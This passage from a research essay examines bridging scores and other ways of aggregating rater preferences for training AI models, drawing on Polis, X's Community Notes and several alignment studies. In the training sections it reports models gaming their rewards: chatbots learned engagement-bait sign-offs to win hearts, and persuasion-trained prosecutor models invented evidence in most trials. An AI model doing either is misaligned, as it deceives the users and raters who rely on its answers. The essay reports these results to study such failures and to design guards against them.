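| Leave out | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Polis gives the same score to a response that puzzled half the group and one that most of the group rejected. Leaving passes out gives the first response 0.81, but that score is based on only 14 people. If members of a minority often decline to answer questions about religion, for example, the score will reflect the few who do answer.

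Asking one follow-up question after each pass would resolve most of this. A team could treat "I don't know enough" as a missing vote, and "I don't mind either way" as acceptance if the question was whether the response is acceptable. It should rewrite any item that a rater says they "can't answer as worded". The follow-up would take a little of each rater's time. The team would also need other software or a separate questionnaire, since a participant in the discussion about the icon rules out letting organisers change Polis's voting options.

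Once the team has the votes, it can calculate the scores twice, once counting passes as disagreement and once leaving them out, and rely only on rankings that hold both times. If most members of a group passed on an item, the group has given too little information for any conversion.

### Reasons, suggestions and edits

Written feedback can give the reason for an objection, which a vote leaves out. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both might get a score of 0.8, although they need different corrections. People also write mixed or uncertain remarks that have no obvious score.

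X has published thousands of written suggestions about AI-written text. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its model Grok drafts a Community Note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 pieces of feedback, mostly ratings. De, Slaughter and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the 10,458 written suggestions into seven types.

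| Main purpose of the suggestion | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Challenge a claim | 40.1% |
| Say whether the post needs a note at all | 21.4% |
| Add context | 15.7% |
| Criticise the sources | 7.3% |
| Express a moral or personal judgement | 6.7% |
| Object to the use of AI | 4.8% |
| Edit the wording | 4.1% |

Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions about sources and 31.3% of edits to the wording, but only 1.2% of value judgements and 4% of objections to AI. This makes sense for a fact-checking note, but it would be a serious flaw in a system for finding common ground, because opinion groups are most likely to differ on value judgements. A team that measured public opinion by the suggestions a model had adopted would overestimate how much people care about sources and wording compared with values.

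On average, the final and best versions of the notes both scored higher than the first. Across 285 revisions that incorporated at least one suggestion, those that responded to a challenge to the main claim gained about 0.085 more in note intercept than the others. Suggestions from people at the ends of the viewpoint scale were associated with smaller gains. But the suggestions may not account for all of the improvement, because X's system replaces poorly rated notes more readily, and an unusually low score tends to rise when new people rate the note.

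Revision also breaks the assumption that raters judge the same items. Each version is a new note with its own ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. By the fifth version, the share was 21.7%. De and colleagues suggest using the people who rate several versions to estimate how the others would have changed their ratings. That seems reasonable if the people who return resemble those who don't, but this is doubtful. Collaborative Notes already attract unusually active and polarised raters, and the median note had five raters across all its versions. Only 1.8% of the notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of notes by AI alone.

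An edit raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A rater who rewrites a chatbot's answer presumably prefers the new version but may have found the original acceptable too, so recording the edit as a disagreement with the original would be a guess. Nobody else has judged the new version, either.

### Extracting statements with a language model

A team with thousands of written comments can have a language model list the opinions in them and record who holds which. OpenAI did something close to this in its 2025 survey, in which more than 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. In one method, a researcher read the results and proposed changes to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. A model then classified each participant's explanation as supporting, refuting or not addressing a proposed change.

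Those three labels could fill a vote matrix, with "did not address it" as a missing vote. But people explaining a ranking mention only what struck them about those four responses, so someone who strongly supports a rule may never bring it up. OpenAI concedes that learning what participants really thought of a proposal would require going back to ask them, which it did not do for the final proposals.

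In the *CoVal* dataset, which grew out of the same survey, each participant saw six ready-made criteria for a prompt and could write others. Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only its author's rating. The scoring rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average scores 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10. That may be acceptable for a diagnostic score, but a bridging score cannot use a statement that only one person has voted on.

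Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list by having a language model merge similar criteria and select up to four compatible ones per prompt, with some human review. They acknowledge that this list often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. Neither request appears on the shorter list. Removing conflicts makes a list easier to apply, but a team would need those conflicts to find opinion groups.

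In a follow-up with 982 people, the response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The scores are informative, but they predict the average opinion better than individual opinions, and a bridging score depends on how individuals differ.

The language model adds errors of its own, and they are of several kinds.

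- Models split text differently. In a pilot for *More Is Not More* (2026), two models found about 12 or 13 opinions in each record, while a third found about 16 because it divided compound claims more finely. If every statement counts equally as a dividing line between raters, changing the model changes the scores.
- Models misread people's positions. In the Collaborative Notes study, two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on how concrete each suggestion was, with a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.5 managed only 0.64 and 0.61 with the same two people.
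- Repeating the work may not reveal the mistakes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) used two separate passes of one model to label countries' statements at Antarctic Treaty meetings as support, disagreement, neutral or unclear. It notes that high agreement between the passes cannot rule out errors that both share.
- Turning a verdict into a number can erase doubt. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, software compares a simulated lawmaker's one-sentence verdict with five reference sentences, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and takes the average of the resulting probabilities. A verdict that the software reads as equally likely to mean 1 or 5 gets a 3, the same as a clearly neutral one.

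Revel and Pénigaud describe systems that go further and infer a whole vote matrix from free text. One of them, Generative Social Choice, summarises participants' comments as fifty items, has a language model infer who would agree with each, and groups participants accordingly. Revel and Pénigaud call this inference uninterpretable. Participants cannot easily tell whether the model has put them in the wrong group.

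The most defensible way to convert written comments into votes is to have a model draft statements from the comments, have people check a sample against the original wording, and then ask raters from every group to vote on the statements. Collaborative Notes works roughly like this, since suggestions shape the draft but ratings determine whether X publishes it. The conversion loses the reasons behind each vote, so the team should keep the original text. If no new vote is possible, a developer can still use the extracted statements to see what people complained about, but should not compute a bridging score from them.

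Developers can also train on the text directly. Luo and colleagues train a model on responses paired with the written feedback each received, so that it learns which responses attract which remarks. When using the model, the developer supplies the desired feedback, such as "correct and efficient". In pilot experiments, this did as well as GRPO or better. In theory, the method multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by the chance that the response would receive that feedback. If the desired feedback were "one random member of every group accepts this", that chance would be the GAC, and the result would match training on log GAC with β at 1. The developer would still need votes to learn which groups accept which responses.

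### Clicks and reactions

User behaviour is the most plentiful kind of feedback and the hardest to convert into votes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers labelled these messages 1 and all others 0, then trained a reward model to predict the label.

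A 0 in this data means only that the user did not send a heart, so it cannot be read as disagreement. The user may have disliked the message, liked it without reacting, or closed the app. The users who do react are also a selected group. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the AI, and often came at the end of a chat. The reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

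The reward model predicted hearts well. Its predictions for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. The heaviest training on it raised that rate by 28%, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Some models also learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without improving the answer.

GAC has an advantage with data like this because it multiplies the groups' scores, which can work even when groups react at different rates. Suppose members of group 1 who approve of a response leave a heart 0.2% of the time, and those in group 2 only 0.05% of the time. Response X has 90% approval in group 1 and 40% in group 2, while response Y has 60% and 70%. The table shows the hearts each response would get from 100,000 views in each group.

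| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 180 | 20 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Y | 120 | 35 | 155 | 4,200 |

X has the higher total because group 1 gives hearts more readily. Y has the higher product, just as it would have the higher GAC score with real votes (0.42 against 0.36), because how readily each group gives hearts multiplies the products for X and Y by the same factor. The minimum doesn't cancel out this difference between the groups, since nearly every minimum would come from group 2.

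This works only if people are equally likely to give a heart to any response they approve of, and Meta's data show that they aren't. A correct refusal would get few hearts in any group and look as if everyone opposed it. The calculation also needs many people to see the same response, but a chatbot usually writes each answer for one user. The groups would have to come from another source, such as a short survey.

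Thumbs up and thumbs down are better suited to being votes than hearts, clicks or reading time because they record both approval and disapproval. A team can count them as votes and treat silence as missing data if it compares only responses to similar requests and checks the results against a random sample of users it asks directly. This leaves out everyone who never presses a button. Hearts, clicks and reading time are safer for choosing which responses to put to a proper vote. A team should not count them as votes where the right answer is often unwelcome, as with medical warnings or refusals, because a lack of hearts there shows very little about whether people would accept the answer.

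## When a high score misleads

Even with proper votes from every opinion group, a statement can score well and still be a poor training target. The groups may have read it differently or made the same mistake. Some raters may have coordinated their votes, or a model may have learned to write whatever raters approve of.

### Vague wording

Bridging scores may favour vague statements, because each group can interpret such a statement in its own way. "AI should respect its users" might mean never insulting anyone to one group and never lecturing anyone to another. Both groups vote agree, but their votes don't show which meaning the model should follow.

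In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, published in October 2026, researchers tested whether vaguer statements really do bridge better. They measured ambiguity by asking whether people agree on what a statement permits. Each rater reads a concrete case and answers two questions: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this? "Permits" with "does not prohibit" counts as 1, the reverse counts as 0, and any other combination counts as 0.5. If x is the average over all raters, then

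disagreement on the case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

Disagreement on a case is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 when x is 0.9, and 1 when x is 0.5. A statement's ambiguity is its average disagreement over many cases.

GPT-5 invented the cases and the raters, and a smaller model played 30 raters per conversation. The researchers applied this to four Polis conversations, each with two opinion groups. One was the Taiwanese consultation on Uber (63 statements). The others, on production and consumption (126), housing (91) and energy (133), came from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. The researchers kept only statements that at least 20% of each group had responded to, and used the lower of the two groups' agreement rates as the bridging score.

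Ambiguity had no significant linear correlation with bridging in any of the four conversations, and changing the 20% threshold never produced a stable positive correlation. In the energy conversation, vaguer statements tended to rank lower, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 at the thresholds where the result was significant. The researchers call this suggestive because it appeared in only one conversation.

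People used a seven-point scale to rate statements written by the Habermas Machine. When the statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. A Polis vote would miss much of this change because Polis counts mild and strong agreement the same.

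The simulated raters matched real ones only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.48 on 20 university speech policies. Nobody checked them against people on the Polis statements, which GPT-5 had translated from Chinese and German. The analysis also did not adjust for length or extreme language.

The measure also pools all raters. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of one and 20% of the other think a principle permits some case. Then x is 0.55 and the disagreement is 0.99. The disagreement would also be 0.99 if 55% of each group thought so, but the groups read the principle differently only in the first situation. Also, a weak average link among ordinary statements is little evidence about the few highest-scoring ones, or about text that a model wrote to score well.

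A team should check each statement it plans to use, though the objection is not a good reason to reject bridging scores. Many passes are a warning, since people often pass on unclear statements. A better check is to give raters from each group a few realistic cases and compare their answers. Asking a language model how vague a statement sounds is no substitute. The researchers built 20 policies, half of which sounded vague but produced agreement on cases, while the other half sounded precise but produced disagreement. Models that rated the wording directly ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

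### Errors that every group shares

A false statement can get a high bridging score, because the score measures approval and people who disagree about politics can share a false belief. In the Seattle conversation, the top statement by GAC was a forecast that customers would pay more. Support in every group shows that many people expected this, which is weak evidence that it happened. The public constitution of 2023 favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and the model trained on it wrongly claimed to learn continuously.

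Bridging gives some protection against partisan errors, because one group will often reject what the other would like to be true, but it doesn't protect against a misconception that both groups picked up from the same news story.

The groups can also agree on something unfair to people who are few or absent among the raters. Suppose 1,000 raters form two groups of 500, with ten blind people in each, and vote on a principle that a chatbot should answer with charts whenever it can. If 90% of each group agreed, the GAC would be 0.81. If all 20 blind raters rejected the principle and 90% of the others in each group agreed, it would be 0.78, still above the 0.723 cut-off used in 2023. People who were not recruited, such as users in other countries when the raters are all American, have no effect on the score.

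A team can find statements that may have either problem by reading them for claims that can be looked up and for burdens on people who hardly voted. Someone who knows the subject should check the claims without seeing the score. The team should ask the affected people directly whether they agree with the statement and report their agreement as a separate figure, because averaging it into a large opinion group would hide it again.

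### What training on the score encourages

Training makes these problems worse because it pushes the model toward whatever raises the score. When Li and colleagues proposed training on community feedback in June 2025, they warned that models might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also warned that notes might converge on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style and become too numerous for human raters to judge.

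The evidence on persuasion is now fairly strong, though it comes from rewards other than bridging scores. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played the juror, and the reward was based mainly on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three rounds. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to count.

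For one model, training increased the average rise in a sceptical juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86. The juror began at a 10% chance of convicting. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the models did not have to lie to do well, but the reward did not depend on whether their tactics were honest.

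In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model to make chat models more persuasive raised their effect on people by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training with the sceptical one. This should worry anyone planning to train on log GAC, because it gives the largest reward for winning over the least supportive group, and false claims may work best on that group. The comparison is imperfect, since the juror in the trials was a model and a bridging reward measures whether people accept a response, not whether it changed their minds.

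Wei and colleagues got their best trade-off by combining instructions about acceptable tactics with penalties for misaligned ones. Training on a few clean examples also helped, but improving a model's ability to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. A developer using a bridging reward should therefore subtract a penalty for false claims rather than count on raters to notice them.

The nearest evidence on blandness comes from AI-written Community Notes, which are scored for bridging even if the models that write them were not trained on those scores. Li and Bakker compared the tags that raters attached to AI and human notes on the same posts. Raters who liked a note praised its sources more often if AI had written it (58.2% against 51.2%). Raters who criticized a note called it argumentative or biased less often if AI had written it (15.4% against 22.3%), but were about as likely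 to call it incorrect (24.0% against 22.6%). The AI notes were thus better liked without seeming more accurate. The tags are only opinions, and they don't suggest that the AI notes were less accurate either.

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, studied a much larger set of 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these notes to the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes succeeded. Part of this gap may come from the choice of posts, since AI writers can only write about posts that enough users have flagged. The most common complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed.

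The feared overload of raters has not happened so far, at least by one measure. AI notes received 304 ratings for each one that X showed, while human notes received 908. Still, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months.

Variety in the notes is a bigger concern. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that the languages and topics the bots chose reflected how their operators had set them up. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) emphasises that human raters still decide which notes X shows, but they can only choose among notes that people or bots have already written.

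A chatbot developer can easily test for blandness by adding a stock evasion to the responses that raters vote on, such as "There are many views on this, and only you can decide." If it scores near the top, raters are rewarding inoffensiveness, and the developer needs to ask them separately whether the response answered the user's question. If the predicted score keeps rising during training while accuracy or new raters' approval stays flat, that is a sign to stop training.

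### Coordinated voting

If 85% of each of two groups agree with a statement, its GAC is 0.72. If a bloc of voters then forms a third group with 5% agreement, the GAC falls to 0.04. Blocking a statement this way also helps the rival statements that the bloc prefers, so one of those may get the highest score.

Polis's rules make this harder without preventing it. The cap of five groups limits how many blocs can have a veto, but one is enough. A third group becomes possible with only 12 raters. The seven-vote minimum excludes people who vote on only one statement, but an organised bloc can easily meet it, since the median conversation has about 32 votes per rater. The main obstacle is the clustering, because Polis adds another group only if the bloc stays clearly separate on the map for long enough.

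The table shows how much the score depends on that. In each of two groups of 100 people, 85% agree, and then 20 more people arrive, one of whom agrees. The values are calculated without smoothing, which would raise the lowest GAC to about 0.06.

| | GAC | Geometric mean weighted by group size | Share of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bloc joins one of the groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
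| Bloc forms a third group | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Weighting by size takes away most of the bloc's power. It would take the same power from 20 members of a real minority.

There is little evidence of actual manipulation in Polis. Gelauff removed two of 271 conversations because of concerns about vote integrity. Manipulation could have gone undetected in the rest, because Polis mostly recognises people by a browser cookie and has weak identity checks.

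Researchers have studied Community Notes more closely, mostly in simulations. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. A minority of 5% to 20% could also suppress specific notes it targeted. Even when raters were honest, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful if the notes themselves were highly polarised. The simulated raters were simpler than real ones and the live system has further safeguards, so these figures are not estimates of what happens on X.

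Scores can also go up through manipulation. In simulations on X's public data, *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts could fake agreement across viewpoints for some lower-quality notes. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

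GAC is meant to let a small group block a principle that everyone else likes. Twenty members of a religious community who reject such a principle are the people a bridging score should protect, and they may well have encouraged one another to vote. But the vote matrix can look identical if the 20 votes come from one person with 20 accounts, so no formula can reliably separate the two cases. Identical votes arriving within an hour are suspicious, but a community newsletter can produce the same pattern.

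A training team can tell the two cases apart by recruiting other people from the same community and checking whether they vote the same way. This is easier for the team than for a public consultation, because the team can choose its raters and verify who they are. It should recruit extra people from small communities, since 1,000 randomly chosen adults would include only about 20 from a community that makes up 2% of the population.

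### A short audit

A team can run four checks before it trains on a set of high-scoring statements or responses.

1. **Repeat the grouping on resampled votes.** Do this a few hundred times, and set aside any item whose score often falls below the cut-off. This exposes groups that depend on chance in sparse votes, but a bloc of 20 will turn up in nearly every resample and look perfectly stable.
2. **Test agreement with new raters from each group.** Place new people in the groups by their votes on a common core of statements, then ask about 100 per group to vote on the high scorers and apply each to a few cases. If true agreement is 85%, a sample of 100 will usually show between 78% and 92%. If hardly any new raters fall into one of the groups, find out who its original members were before letting them block anything.
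3. **Compare the result with plain majority support.** List the items on which the two rankings differ most and see which group caused each difference. A popular item that one group sank deserves a look at that group's reasons. If the rankings barely differ, the bridging score has changed little, and the team shouldn't credit it with protecting anyone.
4. **Check facts separately.** Have people who don't know the scores verify the claims, first in the items themselves and later in a sample of the trained model's answers. The model in training should not do this job. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse at recognising the same invented claims as training went on.

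## Bridging scores compared with other ways of combining preferences

A statement that passes every check can still be the wrong target if the team doesn't need common ground. Other ways of combining preferences also give minorities some influence, but of different kinds. Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to a contested question. All 70 raters in the larger group rank the answers A, C, B from best to worst, and all 30 in the smaller group rank them B, C, A.

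| | Accept it, larger group | Accept it, smaller group | GAC, without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| C | 45% | 45% | 0.20 |

Majority support favours A. Pooled training also favours A, because A's Borda count is 0.70 and C's is 0.50. GAC favours C, although most people in both groups reject it.

### Max-min training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on how far a model trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows with how unusual the group's preferences are and with the share of raters outside the group. They instead fit a reward model to each group, then train the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is doing worst. This requires knowing which rater made each comparison. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm can find them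 by alternately matching raters to reward models and refitting those models.

The method resembles the minimum rule, but it compares the groups' averages over everything the model writes, not their opinions of each response. In the example, suppose acceptance rates serve as rewards and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible. A model that always answers C, the compromise, satisfies 45% of each group. A model that answers A half the time and B half the time satisfies 50% of each group on average, so it scores higher under max-min training. The smaller group has as much influence as the larger one, but half the time it gets an answer that 90% of its members reject. Its losses on one question can also be offset by gains on another.

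*MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using the least favourable weights. In the example, those weights are equal even though the groups differ in size. Rewards fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, so adding 1 to all the smaller group's rewards would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would make the model always answer A.

Small groups are a further problem because a reward model fitted to very few comparisons is unreliable. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a minority needed to make up about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it near parity with the majority. They instead learned a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and used each group's own comparisons only to weight those traits.

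One test of shared traits used film reviews, with a simulated majority that liked short text and a minority that liked text both positive and short. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score rose from 0.59 with max-min training to 0.69 with shared traits. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81. On school mathematics problems, shared traits raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.14 to 0.29, but separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, so a minority of 30% probably doesn't need shared traits. These tests used small models and preferences defined by formulas, so results with real groups may differ.

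### Ensembles that reproduce the split

A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 70 to 30, the models that score the minority's choice higher should have 30% of the weight.

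The method needs several raters per comparison but does not need to know who they are, so it can be used on some datasets from which a bridging score cannot be computed. The number of models needed depends on the permitted error, not the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add one model at a time, training each on the errors the previous ones left.

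They built ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets. Ensembles of only two to four models were better calibrated than any single reward model could be if its preference counts as all or nothing. On a 70–30 split, an all-or-nothing prediction has a squared error of at least 0.3², or 0.09. Three equally weighted models, one of which sides with the minority, have an error of about 0.001. But all-or-nothing predictions are easy to beat, because a pooled Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 70–30 split, although strong training on that reward then magnifies the majority's lead.

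Without rater identities, the ensemble cannot reliably represent a particular community. Suppose again that raters split 70 to 30 on each of ten questions, and the same 30 people dissent every time. Three of ten equally weighted models could give the minority answer to every question. But the ensemble would be just as well calibrated if each model gave the minority answer to only three questions, with three models doing so on each question. No model would then represent the community's views as a whole.

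Halpern and colleagues also prove that a team can remove extreme reward models without losing much calibration, provided it sets the cutoff for "extreme" high enough. A cutoff that is too low could remove the models that side with the minority. For example, a model that always sides with the 30% minority disagrees with a random rater 70% of the time, while the best possible model disagrees 30% of the time. Removing every model that disagrees more than twice as often as the best one would therefore remove that model.

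The team then has to decide how to use the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues suggest training one language model on each reward. They say the team could then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. In the example, random choice satisfies 66% of the larger group and 34% of the smaller one. It suits story writing, where variety is welcome, but is a poor way to choose a chatbot's answer about a medical treatment.

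### Juries of personal reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps a reward model for each person and combines these models by vote whenever the system answers a question. The method first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is then a set of weights on those functions, which earlier work suggests as few as ten comparisons can determine. When a question arrives, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

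The data must show who made each comparison. The outcome for a 30% minority depends on the jury and the voting rule. In the example, a jury that mirrors the raters would choose A under all four rules that Freedman tested, because 70% of jurors rank A first. The design lets a developer who wants to protect the minority replace the voting rule with a bridging score without retraining anything else.

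Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral weights were set by hand. The personal reward models ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. Both exceptions came from the 21st-century jury, which was drawn from a population that was 70% progressive and 30% conservative. When juries mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. The test illustrates that the voting rule can matter, but it can't estimate how often, because it used only three questions and simulated people.

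The historical setting reflects the method's main purpose, which is to keep up with changing values. New participants answer a few old questions, the software calculates their weights, and they replace the oldest jurors. A jury drawn from the last five rounds lags behind current opinion by at most twice the largest shift in opinion between rounds, plus sampling and estimation errors. A bridging score computed from old votes also goes out of date, but a team would have to collect new votes to update it.

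### Separate models or settings

If an answer affects only the person who receives it, there may be no reason to combine preferences. For instance, a setting can satisfy both users who want short answers and users who want long ones. In the example, giving each group its favourite would satisfy 90% of each.

| Rule | Answer | Satisfied, larger group | Satisfied, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, strongly optimised | A | 90% | 10% |
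| Jury under Freedman's four rules | A | 90% | 10% |
| Random choice from a calibrated ensemble | A 70%, B 30% | 66% | 34% |
| Max-min training | A and B equally often | 50% | 50% |
| GAC | C | 45% | 45% |
| Separate settings | Each group's favourite | 90% | 90% |

GAC looks poor here because the compromise is unpopular. If 60% of each group accepted C, max-min training would choose it too.

Separate settings need information about each user, and people who have given little feedback get a poor match. Instructing one model to adopt a group's viewpoint takes fewer resources, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that the results are often inconsistent or stereotyped. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that fixes after deployment address the harm to minorities but not its cause, which is that developers average preferences into a single objective.

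Halpern and colleagues also keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers. And personal settings can't be the only basis for decisions that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help a landlord write a threatening letter.

### One shared statement or a representative set

A proportional, or fair-share, rule chooses a set of statements so that everyone supports at least one of them, even if no single statement has everyone's support.

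Suppose a team wants to choose five statements based on votes from two groups of 50 people. Thirty people in each group approve of the same five statements, which might all be versions of "be honest". The other 20 people in the first group approve only of statement U, and the other 20 in the second group approve only of V. GAC gives each of the five popular statements a score of 0.36 and gives U and V 0, so it selects the five popular statements, and 40 people get no statement they approve of. A proportional rule would select three of the popular statements along with U and V, so the group of 60 would get three places and each group of 20 would get one.

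The proportional set is a better summary of what the 100 people think, but it may be a worse constitution because U and V could contradict each other, and a model cannot then follow both. A proportional set makes sense when people will read the statements side by side, as in a report on a consultation or an answer that sets out several views. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* proposes adding a guarantee of this kind to the ranking of online comments, because ranking for civility or other prosocial qualities can hide legitimate viewpoints.

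There is experimental evidence that people notice the difference. Venkat (2024) ran a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative American sample for a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*. The trial compared Polis's usual summary with one that used an algorithm inspired by social choice theory to try to represent all perspectives, and another that drew on argumentation theory to try to avoid contradictions within a perspective.

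Participants consistently rated the social-choice summary as representing their concerns better than the Polis one. Venkat adds that the method needs more theoretical work before it fits real consultations. The result is good evidence for using a proportional method to summarise opinion, but weak evidence against GAC as a way to choose rules for a chatbot, because the trial compared whole summaries and asked people whether they felt represented, not whether they would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

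### Common ground as a limited veto

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, published in March 2026, defines common ground without first dividing people into groups. It starts from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A statement is common ground if no coalition of people can block it. A coalition can block a statement if its members all agree that a large enough share of the other possible statements are better, and smaller coalitions need a larger share. A coalition of 30% of people must agree on more than 70% of the alternatives, whereas a coalition of 70% must agree on more than 30%.

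In effect, 30% of people who agree with one another can rule out roughly the 30% of options they like least. Three people out of 100 can rule out only the 3% they like least, whereas under GAC a group of three can block any statement. This veto power also protects coalitions that no clustering method would find.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so the paper measures shares by how often the model writes each kind. This choice can determine the outcome. The table shows the rule applied to answers A, B and C.

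| How often the model writes A, C and B | Who can block what | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | The 70 can block C and B | A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | The 70 can block B, and the 30 can block A | C |

Everyone's opinions are the same in both rows. The 30 prefer 67% of the alternatives to A in the first row, which is too few to block it, and 75% in the second, which is enough. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions therefore influences how much protection the minority gets. The researchers acknowledge that the source of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

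To find common ground, the algorithm draws a batch of statements from the model. A randomly chosen person removes the one they like least, and this repeats with another random person until one statement is left. With high probability, the surviving statement is common ground within a margin of error, ε, which makes blocking slightly harder. The number of statements needed grows roughly with 1/ε² and does not depend on how many people there are. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

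For an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 10,800 statements. The first person would have to pick the worst of all of them. Breaking each such question into simple comparisons would take about 58 million in total. A batch of only 30 statements would very probably contain common ground at that margin, but identifying it reliably is much harder. In practice, a team would have to use smaller batches or predict most of the answers.

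Small batches worked well in the paper's experiments. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to simulate 100 voters with different backgrounds on each of six political topics and to write a statement for each voter. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest ε at which each winner counted as common ground among all 100 voters, so a lower ε is better.

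| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze (used by the Habermas Machine) | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0142 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 |

Counting first choices did worse than picking at random on all six topics. The veto rule's success is unsurprising, since it was designed to do well on this measure. Borda count came second. Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count in the ideal case, so by this measure it may find common ground better than its critics expect. The researchers did not test GAC.

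They also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement. This worked fairly well with a mixed population but badly when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a statement written without any information about those voters had an average ε of 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the sampled voters lowered it to 0.11, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule. This suggests that a model's own idea of the middle ground can't replace asking the people concerned, although the voters in this experiment were also simulated.

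### The argument over principle

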